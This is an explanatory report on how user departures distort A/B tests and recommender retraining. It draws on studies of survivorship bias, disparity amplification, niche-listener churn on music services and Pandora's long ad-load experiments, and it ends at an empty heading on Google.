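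Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, forecast a test's later effect from past tests instead of a formula. They find earlier experiments whose day-by-day effects resemble those of the new one, then use a regression on those experiments to make the prediction. They tried the method on data from 196 long experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, using the first 20 days to predict the effect on day 55. Treatment effects generally varied less from day to day than use in the control group did, which makes them easier to extrapolate.

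This might not catch the harm in Ma's example, where the gain in users grows for two periods before it shrinks, so the early results resemble those of a change with a lasting benefit. The forecast would be right only if the company had already run similar harmful changes long enough to see their gains shrink. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms tend to stop obviously bad tests early, which leaves less evidence about how harm develops. They also list adjusting long-term estimates for the continuing arrival of new users as an unsolved problem.

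### People who go missing from long tests

Running a test until the population settles would avoid the need to forecast, but long tests have their own problems. In *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) use examples of such tests to discuss unstable cookies, survivorship bias, selection bias and false trends. They warn that these can affect the measured result more than the change being tested. Many websites recognise visitors by cookies, which are small files, so someone who deletes theirs looks like one user leaving and another arriving.

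Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from the people who remain. An analyst can introduce it by discarding the first weeks of data, a sensible precaution because users often react to the novelty of a change. Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Survivorship Bias" mean?* describes an eight-week test in which the analyst uses only the last four weeks. By then, users who disliked the new version are much less likely to be around. If the hours example starts with ten users of each type in each version and admits no newcomers, the users still present at the start of the fifth week average 9.3 hours under the new recommender and 6 under the old one, although nobody has changed how much they use the service (own calculation). The result reverses when everyone originally assigned to each version is counted, with zero hours for those who left. The average is then 3.3 hours under the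 new recommender and 3.9 under the old one.

A longer test includes more of the light users whom a short test misses, which reduces the bias toward heavy users. But *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, 2019) shows that this bias usually shrinks only in inverse proportion to the test's length, so doubling the duration halves it. A longer test also gives dissatisfied users more time to leave.

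Companies can detect some missing users by counting. If a test assigns half its participants to each version, the numbers available for analysis should also be about equal. A larger gap than chance would explain is called a sample ratio mismatch. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* says the company checks for this before showing any results to the team behind a test. In one analysis, about 6% of Microsoft's tests failed the check. In one test that failed, the news site MSN increased the number of rotating cards at the top of its page from 12 to 16, and engagement appeared to fall. But some people had used the new version so heavily that bot-detection software had removed them from the data. With those users restored, engagement had risen. *What is a Sample Ratio Mismatch?*, from the music service Spotify, advises against trusting any result until the experimenters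 have found and fixed the cause of the mismatch.

The check's power depends on the size of the test. Microsoft flags a test only when chance would produce so large a gap in user numbers less than once in 2,000 tests. With a million participants, one version has to lose about 0.7% more of its users than the other to reach that threshold, and with 10,000 it has to lose about 7% more (own calculation). The check also compares only the number of users, so it would miss a case where one version loses light users and the other loses an equal number of heavy ones. In Ma's example, the new algorithm has more users at first. Microsoft notes that a surplus in the new version often indicates higher engagement or better performance, but that conclusion would be wrong here.

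Experimenters can also include departures in the metric. In *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, Simionato, Tonon and colleagues at Huawei (2026) multiply the metric's average among remaining users by the share who remain, then add up the results over time. This estimates how much value each user will generate before leaving. Their example is a streaming service that inserts an advertisement between streams. People click on the new advertisements at first and later learn to ignore them, while some get annoyed and leave.

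To test the method, the researchers took 14 days of click data from 41,768 users who had all received the same version, then added an artificial boost to clicks and artificial departures for half of them. Across 100 simulations, a standard analysis of the first week found an average gain of 0.32. The estimated long-run effect per active user was 0.02, close to zero, but the change in lifetime value was −0.70. A team that looked only at active users would have concluded that the advertisements did no lasting harm. The simulations show that the measure can recover a loss the researchers built in, but they don't show how often real changes cause such a loss. The method also extrapolates departures from at most two weeks of data, a short period for estimating how fast people leave.

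## Retraining on the users who remain

In Ma's model, the platform chooses a recommender once and the population adjusts to it. Real platforms keep retraining their recommenders on data from current users, so the next recommender changes as users join or leave. If the recommender serves one group badly, some of that group leave. The group then carries less weight in the next round of training, so the new recommender serves its remaining members even worse.

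This can happen without anyone planning it. In this loop, each model only minimises its average error on the people using the service now. On Krueger and colleagues' news site, by contrast, the copying procedure rewarded networks for the audiences they ended up with.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, analysed the loop mathematically. They use "representation disparity" to mean a low average error that hides a high error for a small group. A speech recogniser has this problem if it works well overall but badly for people with minority accents. They call the widening of this gap through retraining "disparity amplification".

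### Three rounds of the loop

The model runs in rounds. For each group k, the number of users in the next round is

λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here λₖ is the group's expected number of users, Rₖ is its average error under the current model, and bₖ is its fixed number of newcomers. The function ν gives the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the error rises. This assumes that badly served users leave, and *Stay or Stray* (2026) reports evidence for this from a commercial music service. After each round, the platform trains a new model to minimise α₁R₁ + α₂R₂ + …, where αₖ is the group's current share of users.

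In an example invented for this report, a music service chooses one setting between 0 and 1 for how obscure its playlists are. Mainstream listeners want 0 and niche listeners want 1. A listener's error is the squared distance between the setting and what they want, so average error is lowest when the setting equals the niche listeners' share of the audience. In each round, the fraction of each group that leaves equals its error, which is one of the retention rules Hashimoto and colleagues use, and 125 new listeners of each kind join.

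The service starts with 600 mainstream and 400 niche listeners, so it chooses a setting of 0.40. The mainstream error is 0.40² = 0.16 and the niche error is 0.60² = 0.36. In the first round, 96 mainstream and 144 niche listeners leave. After the newcomers arrive, the service has 629 mainstream and 381 niche listeners, and retraining moves the setting to 0.38.

| Round | Mainstream listeners | Niche listeners | Setting | Mainstream error | Niche error | Average error |
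|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 629 | 381 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.235 |
| 3 | 664 | 358 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.228 |
| 4 | 708 | 332 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.217 |

After ten rounds of retraining, the service has 1,278 mainstream listeners and 170 niche ones, and its error for the niche listeners has reached 0.78. The niche group never disappears, because 125 new people join it each round, but few of them stay for long.

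Average error falls in every round, and most of the improvement is a selection effect. The original setting of 0.40 would have an average error of 0.224 on the fourth-round audience. The change in audience therefore accounts for about 0.016 of the 0.023 improvement, and refitting the model accounts for the rest.

The total number of users also rises, from 1,000 to 1,040 by the fourth round. As in Ma's model, whether users leave depends on the same error that is being averaged, so a lower average error means fewer departures overall. A company that tracks its total number of users would see steady growth while the niche listeners' experience got worse.

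### When an even split is unstable

If the service had started with 500 listeners of each kind, it would have chosen 0.5. Each group would have an error of 0.25 and would lose 125 listeners a round, exactly as many as join. This balance could last indefinitely if nothing disturbed it, but a small disturbance might grow. Hashimoto and colleagues show that for k groups with equal numbers and equal error R, it does grow if

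ρ > k × (1 − ν(R)) ÷ (−ν′(R))

The left side measures how strongly the groups compete for the model. ρ reflects how much error shifts from one group to the others when that group grows slightly and the platform retrains. Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of ∇L H⁻¹ ∇Lᵀ, where ∇L contains the slope of each group's error with respect to the model's parameters and H is the curvature of the average error. On the right, 1 − ν(R) is the fraction of users who leave each round, and −ν′(R) is how sharply retention falls as error rises.

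In the music example, ρ is 1 and the right side is 2 × 0.25 ÷ 1 = 0.5, so the even split is unstable. A small gap between the two groups' sizes grows by about a quarter each round (own calculation). Hashimoto and colleagues give a similar example in which users want −1 or +1 and the fraction who stay is e^(−R). There ρ is 4 and the right side is about 3.4, so that split is unstable too.

The condition also shows what would weaken the loop. If a model can serve each group without affecting the others, ρ is zero. A well-personalised recommender may come close to this, but the music service has to give everyone the same setting. Turnover unrelated to quality also weakens the loop, provided newcomers arrive in equal numbers. In the music example, the even split would be stable if, on top of those leaving over quality, more than a quarter of each group left every round and enough newcomers replaced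 them (own calculation).

If the model is trained to minimize absolute instead of squared error, the best single setting is the median user's preference. Once one of two groups is even slightly larger, the model is set to exactly that group's preference, and no retention rule can make an even split stable.

Chance alone can start the process. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a classifier used by two groups, each of which gained 1,000 new users a round. A single decision rule could work well for both groups, and the classifier began with similar accuracy on each. Random differences then gave it slightly more data from one group, and in most runs its accuracy on the other group dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds.

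### Training for the worst-served users

A platform could protect a group by tracking its error, but it often doesn't know which groups exist or who belongs to them. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore propose distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst average error over many reweightings of the current users. Their limit on the reweighting is

χ² distance from the actual mix ≤ (1/α_min − 1)²

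where α_min is the smallest share of users that a protected group can have. Counting only the members of such a group is one of the permitted reweightings, so the worst case is always at least as high as the group's own error. Pushing down the worst case therefore puts a ceiling on that error, even if nobody has identified the group.

The training procedure picks a threshold η and minimises the average of max(error − η, 0)². It ignores anyone whose error is below the threshold and gives the largest errors the most weight. In the simulated classification task, this kept accuracy at about 80%. When the minority made up only 1% of the data, accuracy for that group was still around 75%.

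In the music example, minimising the worse group's error gives a setting of 0.5. If the groups start with 600 and 400 listeners, they have 575 and 425 in the next round, and the gap keeps shrinking by a quarter each round. But average error is 0.25, compared with 0.24 under ordinary training, and total users stay at 1,000 instead of growing. A company that judged the two methods by either measure would choose ordinary training (own calculation).

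Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on people, using a system that suggests the next word as someone types. They used 366,361 tweets that earlier work had sorted into African-American and Standard-American English according to estimated demographics. They trained an ordinary and a robust model on each of five mixes, in which between 10% and 90% of the tweets were African-American English. Then 1,000 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 50 for each combination of dialect and model, each retyped ten tweets with the model's help. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing.

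The researchers used the answers in their retention equation to simulate how the user base would change. For the minority dialect, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85, but it did slightly worse for the majority. If those retention rates persisted and new users arrived at the same rate under both methods, the minority group would eventually be twice as large with the robust method (own calculation).

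These results show that the training mix and method affect how people rate a system, but they are weaker evidence about whether users leave. The researchers assigned the dialects, so the workers didn't necessarily speak the dialect they typed. The workers had no service to leave, and "retention" measured what they said they would do. Satisfaction also didn't follow the models' training error exactly. Workers' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words.

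The robust method protects anyone with a high error, including people who are poorly served within a group that does well on average, and an attacker can exploit this by creating data that looks like a neglected minority. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the method preserves small groups over time, but only if errors stay low enough to retain them, which they say is hard to verify in practice. They consider it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, where the people it protects may differ from the groups that have historically faced discrimination.

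### Fairness rules that don't stop departures

When a platform does know which group each user belongs to, it can impose a fairness rule every time it retrains. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) shows that several common rules fail to stop the loop. It studies a classifier that accepts people whose score exceeds a threshold, and the threshold can differ between two groups. In the model, users are more likely to leave if the classifier makes more errors on their group.

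One rule requires the same threshold for both groups, another the same false positive rate, and a third the same acceptance rate. Under each rule, raising one group's threshold means raising the other's. Many pairs of thresholds satisfy the rule, and the platform picks the pair with the lowest average error. As one group grows, it counts for more in that average, and the platform moves to a pair that suits that group better. The other group's error rises and more of its members leave, even though the platform has followed the rule in every round.

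Zhang and colleagues prove that once the groups' shares begin to change, they keep moving in the same direction. The proof assumes that the population starts small and grows, with the groups initially in proportion to their arrivals. With fixed distributions of scores, the ratio of the groups settles at

(arrivals of a ÷ arrivals of b) × (departure rate of b ÷ departure rate of a)

If two groups of users arrive in equal numbers, and 10% of one group leave each round against 20% of the other, the first group ends up twice as large (own calculation). Requiring equal error for both groups makes them leave at equal rates, so the population keeps the same proportions as the arrivals.

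Simulations by Zhang and colleagues showed the same pattern. Under the three other rules, one group could dominate even when more members of the other group were arriving, and small changes in arrivals could produce a very different final population. They also trained income classifiers on census data, but the dataset did not record departures, so they had to simulate those too.

The rule should equalise whatever makes people leave. A music service that gave every group the same number of recommendations could still lose niche listeners if the recommendations didn't suit them. Equalising error could fail too, for instance if loan applicants leave because they were rejected, whether or not the rejections were correct. Choosing the right rule therefore requires knowing why people leave as well as which group they belong to. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that platforms often don't fully know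 why people leave.

### Newcomers who resemble current users

The models so far assume that each group's arrivals stay constant, which limits how far a group can shrink. But people often join a service because others like them use it, a tendency called homophily. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a platform of 1,000 users where newcomers arrive this way. The slightly smaller group on that platform is also less likely to receive recommendations, and therefore less likely to stay.

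On average, the smaller group shrinks from 495 members to about 260 after ten rounds and 110 after twenty. If half of all newcomers came from each group, it would settle at about 455 members (own calculations). The difference in recommendations therefore has only a modest effect on its own, but combined with homophily it makes the smaller group nearly disappear.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation in which the recommender retrains as its users change. One group's average interest in an item is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other's is 0.3. The system uses each user's past clicks to predict whether they will be interested, and shows them the item if the predicted probability exceeds one half. Users who don't see the item leave, newcomers replace them in proportion to the current mix of the two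 groups, and the system retrains on the new data.

After 10,000 steps, the less interested group has fallen from 504 members to 89, where it stays. The remaining members of both groups have a high interest in the item. Average interest among active users has therefore risen, although no individual's interest has changed. The decline probably stops because the system now recommends the item to almost everyone who is left.

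### Leaving for a better service

All these models treat departure as a loss, but people who leave one service may join another that suits them better. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to several services. In its model, each group of users shifts towards the services with the lowest error for that group, and each service retrains on its current users.

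Suppose a second music service opens with a setting of 0.6 while the first is at 0.4. Niche listeners have an error of 0.16 on the new service and 0.36 on the old one, so they start to switch. As they do, retraining moves the two settings further apart. Eventually one service offers 0 to mainstream listeners, the other offers 1 to niche listeners, and everybody's error is zero. A single service could not get average error below 0.25 for an evenly split population (own calculation).

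Dean and colleagues prove that total error across all users and services never rises under this process. It falls when users move to a service that suits them better, and again when services refit their models. The total still counts users who leave a service, so their departure alone cannot lower it, though it can lower that service's average error. Stable outcomes almost always assign each group to a single service.

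The first service's records could look much the same whether its niche listeners found a better alternative or gave up on streaming. In both cases they stop visiting and average error falls. One would need to know what they did next to tell whether leaving harmed them.

The process can also settle on a poor arrangement. Suppose 45% of users want a setting of 0, 45% want 1, and 10% want 5. With two services, the best arrangement is for one to offer 0.5 to both large groups and the other to offer 5 to the small one. But if one service starts with only the first group, and the other serves everyone else with a setting of about 1.7, no user has a reason to switch. Total error is then almost six times as high as in the best arrangement (own calculation, adapted from an example by Dean and colleagues).

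Dean and colleagues also ran a simulation that started with two services and 50 groups of users. They repeatedly split a randomly chosen service in two and let users sort themselves again. Total error fell as the number of services grew, but some groups ended up with higher error than before. In another simulation, which used commuting data from the 2018 California census, six racial groups also sorted themselves among three services. The researchers caution that such separation may be harmful where it matters that different groups use the same service. Their model also lets people switch services freely, a strong assumption for services that people use because their friends do.

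## Niche listeners on a music service

Models of retraining assume that people who get poor recommendations are more likely to leave. *Stay or Stray* compares that assumption with data on about 410 million interactions from a commercial music service. The paper doesn't name the service, though two of its authors work at Amazon Music. Listeners who mostly chose obscure items left at about twice the rate of listeners who mostly chose popular ones. The researchers attribute this to popularity bias, a recommender's tendency to show popular items more than its users' tastes warrant. The logs are consistent with that explanation but don't rule out others.

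### Who left

The logs record what each person clicked, when, and how far down the list it was. The researchers call an item popular if its overall popularity is in the "top 70-th percentile", which probably means the most popular 30%. All other items are niche. A niche-heavy user has at least 70% of their interactions with niche items, and a popular-heavy user has at least 70% with popular ones. Everyone else is mixed. A user has churned after 30 days in a row without an interaction.

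Close to half of the niche-heavy users churned, compared with about a quarter of the popular-heavy users. If a fifth of a service's listeners were niche-heavy and the rest popular-heavy, these churn rates would cut the niche-heavy share to about a seventh, not counting new users (own calculation).

Users who left the service had tended to click items lower in the list. The researchers infer that these users preferred niche items, which the recommender had ranked below the hits. But new listeners could also produce this pattern. The recommender still has little data on their tastes, so good matches end up further down the list, and new listeners may leave more often for reasons unrelated to ranking.

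Niche listeners could also leave because the catalogue lacks the music they want, or because a specialist service has more of it. In either case, a better ranking of the same catalogue might not keep them.

Another problem with the 70% rule is that it can sort people by how much they listen as well as by taste. Suppose everyone has identical tastes and picks a niche item 30% of the time. Half the users make 3 choices and the other half make 50. By chance, 2.7% of the light users pick three niche items and count as niche-heavy, while almost none of the heavy users reach the required 35 out of 50. The popular-heavy group contains 34% of the light users and 57% of the heavy ones. If half the light users and a tenth of the heavy users leave, the churn rate is 50% in the niche-heavy group and 25% in the popular-heavy group (own calculation). This invented example produces the same gap as the real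 service without any difference in taste. Comparing users who listen similar amounts would show how much of the real gap arises this way.

### Breadth of taste at Spotify

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) made that kind of comparison in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, although they studied how varied people's listening was, not how obscure. They represented each song as a point in a 40-dimensional space, where songs that often appear in the same playlists are close together. A listener's score is the average similarity between the songs they played and the centre of those songs. Specialists, whose songs are similar to each other, score high, and generalists score low.

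The researchers checked whether tens of millions of paying users who were active in July 2018 were still active a year later. They grouped users by the number of tracks played to compare people with similar activity levels. Among the least active users, specialists had a churn rate 30 percentage points above the overall average, and generalists were 5 points above it. Among highly active users, specialists were 3 points above the average and generalists 7 points below.

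Differences in activity alone can't explain these gaps of 25 and 10 points. But Anderson and colleagues point out that varied listening and staying with a service may both be signs of an engaged music lover, so making someone's listening more varied might not keep them on the service. Users' scores a year apart had a correlation of 0.56, which suggests that varied listening is partly a lasting trait.

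A specialist can have mainstream taste, like someone who plays only current chart pop, and a generalist can have niche taste, like someone who moves between Tuvan throat singing and early synthesiser records. The Spotify result therefore shows that churn varies with breadth of taste among people who listen about equally often, but it doesn't confirm that niche listeners leave more.

Anderson and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment on ranking by popularity. For a week, they varied the order of songs in seven playlists, each covering one decade of music, for 540,000 users of the free service. Ranking songs by similarity to the listener's past choices instead of by popularity raised the number of songs played by 10% among generalists and 26% among specialists. Skips also rose, by 5% and 3% respectively. This is causal evidence that ranking by popularity suits some listeners much worse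 than others. However, the experiment didn't measure whether anyone left, and it covered only free users, whereas the churn figures come from subscribers.

### Why engagement can favour popular items

*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) separates several meanings of "popularity bias". The term can mean that recommended items are popular in absolute terms, that recommendations concentrate on a few items, or that a user's recommendations are more popular than what that user has chosen before. Only the last directly describes a niche listener who keeps getting hits.

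Recommenders don't always favor items more popular than those in users' histories. Schirmer and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Music, tested a standard recommender on two sets of film ratings, one of beer ratings and one of visits to places in Tokyo, but not on music data. For films and beers, its recommendations tended to be less popular than the items in users' histories, and for places in Tokyo they were about as popular. These are averages across users, so some niche users may still have received recommendations that were too popular for their tastes.

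A recommender can nonetheless have a reason to favour hits. In the model of Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, a user sees two items at a time and chooses one of them or an outside option, which means doing something else. The outside option has an average value of 0. Popular items have the same positive average value for everyone. Niche items are worth a great deal to a small fraction p of users, (1 − p)/p on average, and −1 to everyone else. Random variation in each value means that people sometimes choose an item they usually like less. If the two items have average values V₁ and V₂, then

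chance of choosing an item = (e^V₁ + e^V₂) ÷ (1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂)

and the average value of the user's choice is ln(1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂). Suppose a popular item is worth 1 and one user in ten loves niche items, which are then worth 9 to that user. The table compares two policies for a single visit (own calculation).

| | Two popular items | One popular, one niche |
|---|---|---|
| Most users choose an item | 84% | 76% |
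| Niche lovers choose an item | 84% | almost 100% |
| Average engagement | 84% | 78% |
| Average value to users | 1.86 | 2.17 |

Niche lovers get far more value from the mixed list, but each choice adds the same amount to engagement however much the user enjoys it. Their engagement can rise by at most 16 points, because they already choose something 84% of the time. The loss of 9 points among the other nine tenths of users outweighs this gain. Besbes and colleagues prove that when niche lovers are rare enough, showing only popular items maximises engagement, even for a platform that values future visits and could learn each user's taste.

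A platform that follows this policy also never learns which users are niche lovers, because they respond to hits exactly as everyone else does. If all of them left for good, engagement per remaining user would still be 84%, but total use would fall by a tenth. The model excludes such departures, since a user who chooses the outside option always returns for the next visit.

Besbes and colleagues propose starting with one item of each type and switching to popular items for users who don't respond to the niche ones. If the platform gives each visit 99% of the weight of the one before, this loses 0.12% of engagement and raises the value to users by 53% when niche lovers are very rare. The size of the gain depends on assuming that niche lovers are more enthusiastic the rarer they are. Under this assumption, when they make up one user in a hundred, a niche item is worth 99 times as much to them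 as a popular one.

In *Playing to the Algorithm*, Schnidman (2026) estimates a smaller effect with a model fitted to Spotify data. If Spotify ranked songs only by popularity and ignored individual taste, listeners' welfare would be about 5% lower than under its actual recommendations. The estimate accounts for record labels releasing different songs in response.

### How the niche group disappears

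*Stay or Stray* models what happens if niche users do leave. Every potential user belongs to a mainstream or a niche group, and p is now the mainstream share of all potential users. Each group has an attendance rate, the chance that a member shows up. The recommender describes each visitor by a list of numbers, multiplies these by a set of weights θ, and adds up the results. It treats the visitor as mainstream if the total is positive and as niche if it is negative. Writing μ₁ and μ₋₁ for the average descriptions of the two groups,

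mainstream attendance rises when θ · μ₁ > 0

niche attendance rises when θ · μ₋₁ < 0

A group's attendance rises when the recommender classifies its average member correctly and falls otherwise. The recommender's weights adjust quickly while attendance changes slowly, so the recommender is always almost perfectly fitted to its current audience. As in other versions of the retraining loop, growth in the mainstream group can shift the weights until they misclassify the average niche user.

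The researchers derive a threshold for p, the mainstream share of potential users, above which niche attendance falls to zero and mainstream attendance rises to 100%. The threshold is 0.35 in their baseline simulation. The niche group disappears when half of all potential users are mainstream, but everyone in both groups ends up attending when a quarter are. Because the threshold is below one half, a mainstream group can drive out a larger niche group. This happens because the simulation gives mainstream users more distinctive descriptions, which the weights fit more easily. Both groups survive, whatever their sizes, if their average descriptions point in sufficiently opposite directions.

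The threshold also moves as attendance changes. One run starts with two groups of equal size, each with an attendance rate of 50%, and a threshold of 0.532. Both rates rise at first, but the mainstream rate rises faster. When mainstream attendance has reached 60.1% and niche attendance 50.6%, the threshold has dropped to 0.49, below the mainstream share. Niche attendance then falls to zero. Anyone who looked only at the early part of this run would conclude that the recommender was keeping both groups.

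Half of each group attends at the start of this run, and all of the mainstream group and none of the other attends at the end, so total attendance is unchanged. The share of visitors whom the recommender classifies correctly rises from 71% to 99%. About 15 points of this increase come from the change in who attends, since the original weights already classified about 87% of mainstream visitors correctly. The rest comes from refitting the weights to mainstream visitors (own calculation).

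To apply the model to the music service, the researchers turned each listener's logged choices into a list of numbers. They split listeners into two groups by whether popular items made up more than half of their choices, which leaves no mixed group. They estimated each group's size, average and spread, then ran the model for 100,000 steps. The niche group disappeared, as predicted from the threshold.

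The researchers overstate their case when they call this "concrete evidence" that the model captures bias in real recommenders. They estimated the two groups' characteristics from data, but they assumed how listeners react to being misclassified. The simulated collapse follows from that assumption, and they didn't check the result against what later happened to the service's audience.

They propose training the recommender to have the same error rate for both groups, which reduced popularity bias in their experiments. As with the classifiers that Zhang and colleagues studied, this helps retain users only if errors are what make them leave. Schirmer and colleagues propose an alternative that doesn't require dividing users into groups. It estimates whether each user's recommendations are more or less popular than the user's past choices, then adjusts the recommender's internal calculations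 to close the gap, without retraining.

### An experiment to identify the cause

A music service could test whether popularity bias drives niche listeners away by running a randomized experiment. It would first classify listeners by taste, using their plays from before the experiment and leaving out anyone with too few to classify reliably. It would then give a random half of each group recommendations that match the popularity of their past choices, while keeping the catalogue and price the same. The results would include everyone assigned to either half, even those who left. If the new recommendations reduced churn among niche listeners, the old ones must have caused some of their departures. If churn didn't change, the catalogue, competitors or the listeners themselves would more likely explain the departures.

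Such a test wouldn't need to be very large. If half of the niche listeners would normally leave during the test, about 10,000 in each version would usually be enough to detect a fall in that share to 48% (own calculation, for 80% power at the 5% significance level). But the test would have to be long, because under the 30-day definition of churn, nobody can count as having left during a two-week test.

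Existing live tests fall short of this design. *Breaking the Loop* (2026) reports attempts to show more new and less popular music on YouTube Music's home page. Most versions ran for two weeks, which the paper describes as short for measuring effects on retention. *ConAlign* (2026) describes a longer test, at the short-video platform Kuaishou, of a method that offsets bias in the recommender's training data. The method made recommendations more diverse and raised daily active users by 0.069% (confidence interval 0.01% to 0.13%). This suggests that a less biased recommender can retain slightly more people, but the result covers all users together. If the whole gain had come from a group making up a tenth of users, that group's daily active users would have risen by about 0.7% (own calculation).

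The service would also need to record how much the niche listeners used it. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) finds that in several public datasets, a significant number of users with niche tastes are highly active, while highly active users are unusually rare among those with mainstream tastes. This may be partly arithmetic, since someone who tries a thousand items can't stick to the hundred most popular. But if niche listeners on a music service are also its heavier users, losing them would lower both total listening and average listening per active user.

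## Advertising load and departures at Pandora and Google

Companies have run long randomised experiments, like the one proposed for niche listeners, on advertising, which also annoys users. Ad load is the amount of advertising a user gets, such as the number of ads per hour of music. It differs from item ranking because ads interrupt a playlist without changing which songs are on it, and each ad earns money directly. But the measurement problem is the same, because an annoying change can bring immediate gains while users take months to react, and those who leave are no longer counted in averages over active users.

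Ranking experiments have shown similar delays. Sigerson and colleagues cite one in which Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant. Users put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. In another, YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group.

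### Twenty-one months of ads at Pandora

From June 2014 to April 2016, the internet radio service Pandora varied how many audio ads people heard on its mobile apps. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 34.4 million people who used the free, ad-supported service at least once during the experiment. Pandora randomly assigned 1% of its listeners to each of nine groups and another 10% to a control group. The nine groups were due to hear three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of one, one and a half or two ads per break. Pandora assigned new listeners in the same way throughout, so the experiment includes arrivals as well as departures, as does the steady state in Ma's model.

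The heaviest ad load was meant to be four times the lightest, but listeners in the lightest group heard 2.7 ads an hour and those in the heaviest heard 5.0, compared with 3.6 in the control group. The gap was smaller than planned because Pandora couldn't always find an advertiser for a slot and the experiment didn't cover its website. The number of ads each person heard also depended on their listening habits, so Goli and colleagues estimated the effect of an extra ad per hour using only the differences in average ad load that random assignment had caused between the groups.

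Listening fell in almost a straight line as the ad load rose. In the final month, the group with the most ads listened for 2.9% fewer hours than the control group, and the group with the fewest listened for 1.8% more. Each extra ad per hour reduced listening by 2.1%. Whether the ads came in a few long breaks or many short ones made little difference.

### Listening less and leaving

Total hours can fall because people leave or because those who stay listen less. Goli and colleagues split total hours into three factors:

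total hours = active listeners × days per active listener × hours per active day

An extra ad per hour reduced the number of people active in the final month by 0.92%, the number of days each of them listened by 0.95%, and the hours per active day by 0.40%. Departures therefore account for about 40% of the lost listening. The rest comes from people who stayed, mostly because they listened on fewer days.

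A company that tracked only hours per active listener would have seen a fall of about 1.4%, or two thirds of the true loss (own calculation). Unlike the average in the 100-user example, Pandora's still fell, because the drop in listening among those who stayed outweighed any selection effect.

The departures may still have raised average listening at Pandora. The increase would have been largest, at about 0.9%, if the missing 0.92% had hardly listened at all. In that case, listening among those who remained would have fallen by about 2.3%, not 1.4% (own calculation). A second analysis by Goli and colleagues suggests the actual effect was much smaller. It compares listeners with their own behaviour before the experiment, which removes differences in how much they listened to begin with, and also finds a fall of about 1.4% per active listener.

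People who dislike ads most may also have left early, making the remaining listeners look more tolerant of ads than the original group. Goli and colleagues checked for this by repeating the analysis six months into the experiment, when fewer people had left. They found no sign of it but acknowledge that they can't rule it out.

Some listeners paid $4.99 a month for an ad-free subscription. For every million people in the experiment, an extra ad per hour led to about 1,450 more subscribers and about 3,400 more people who had left by the end (own calculation). Pandora counts people as having left if they have not listened for two months. Listeners aged 18 to 24 were nearly four times as likely to respond by leaving as by subscribing. Among those over 55, the two responses were about equally common, although the estimate for leaving is imprecise. A heavier ad load thus changes the makeup of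 the audience as well as its size.

Ads had a small effect on departures compared with ordinary turnover. About 53% of people in the control group had left by the end of the experiment, and an extra ad per hour would have raised that share by about a third of a percentage point (own calculation).

Such a small response leaves a company plenty of room to add advertising. The group with the heaviest ad load heard about a third more ads in total than the control group, despite listening less (own calculation). Whether this would have been profitable depends on what advertisers would pay for the extra slots, and Pandora was already leaving some unfilled. Goli and colleagues suggest that raising the ad load for everyone might drive away too many listeners. Their agreement with Pandora prevented them from publishing a full comparison of costs and benefits.

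### How much a short test would have missed

Listeners' response to advertising grew for about a year and mostly levelled off after 12 to 15 months. A 1% increase in ad load reduced listening by about 0.02% early in the experiment and by 0.07% by the end. Goli and colleagues conclude that a test of a month or two could have understated the long-run effect by a factor of three.

The table shows how much an extra ad per hour changed each measure among people who had listened in the month before the experiment.

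| Measure | After 6 months | After 21 months |
|---|---|---|
| Total hours | −0.97% | −2.19% |
| Number of active listeners | −0.46% | −1.07% |
| Days per active listener | −0.62% | −0.97% |
| Hours per active day | −0.04% | −0.46% |

The six-month change in hours per active day is too small to distinguish from zero, so a team that judged the ads by this metric could have concluded that they did no harm.

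In a later experiment on more than seven million Pandora users, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, 2024) found that the effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months, while the effect on listening took more than a year to settle. If the earlier experiment followed the same pattern, a six-month test would have captured the full gain in subscriptions but less than half of the lost listening. Such a test would make a heavy ad load look better than it is, for much the same reason as in Ma's example.

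Pandora's experience also shows that ordinary usage data can be misleading. Among the 18 million people in the control group, whose ad load the experiment hadn't changed, Goli and colleagues compared those who happened to hear more ads with those who heard fewer. Each extra ad per hour was associated with a rise in churn of 1.4 percentage points, or 2.4 after adjusting for age, location and earlier listening. The experiment's estimate of the true effect was 0.34 points. The comparison also suggested that more ads reduce subscriptions, when in fact more ads increase them.

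One probable cause is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears an ad. Someone who listens all day uses up the available ads and then hears fewer per hour, so heavy listening lowers the ad load, and a lower ad load also increases listening.

### Learned blindness at Google

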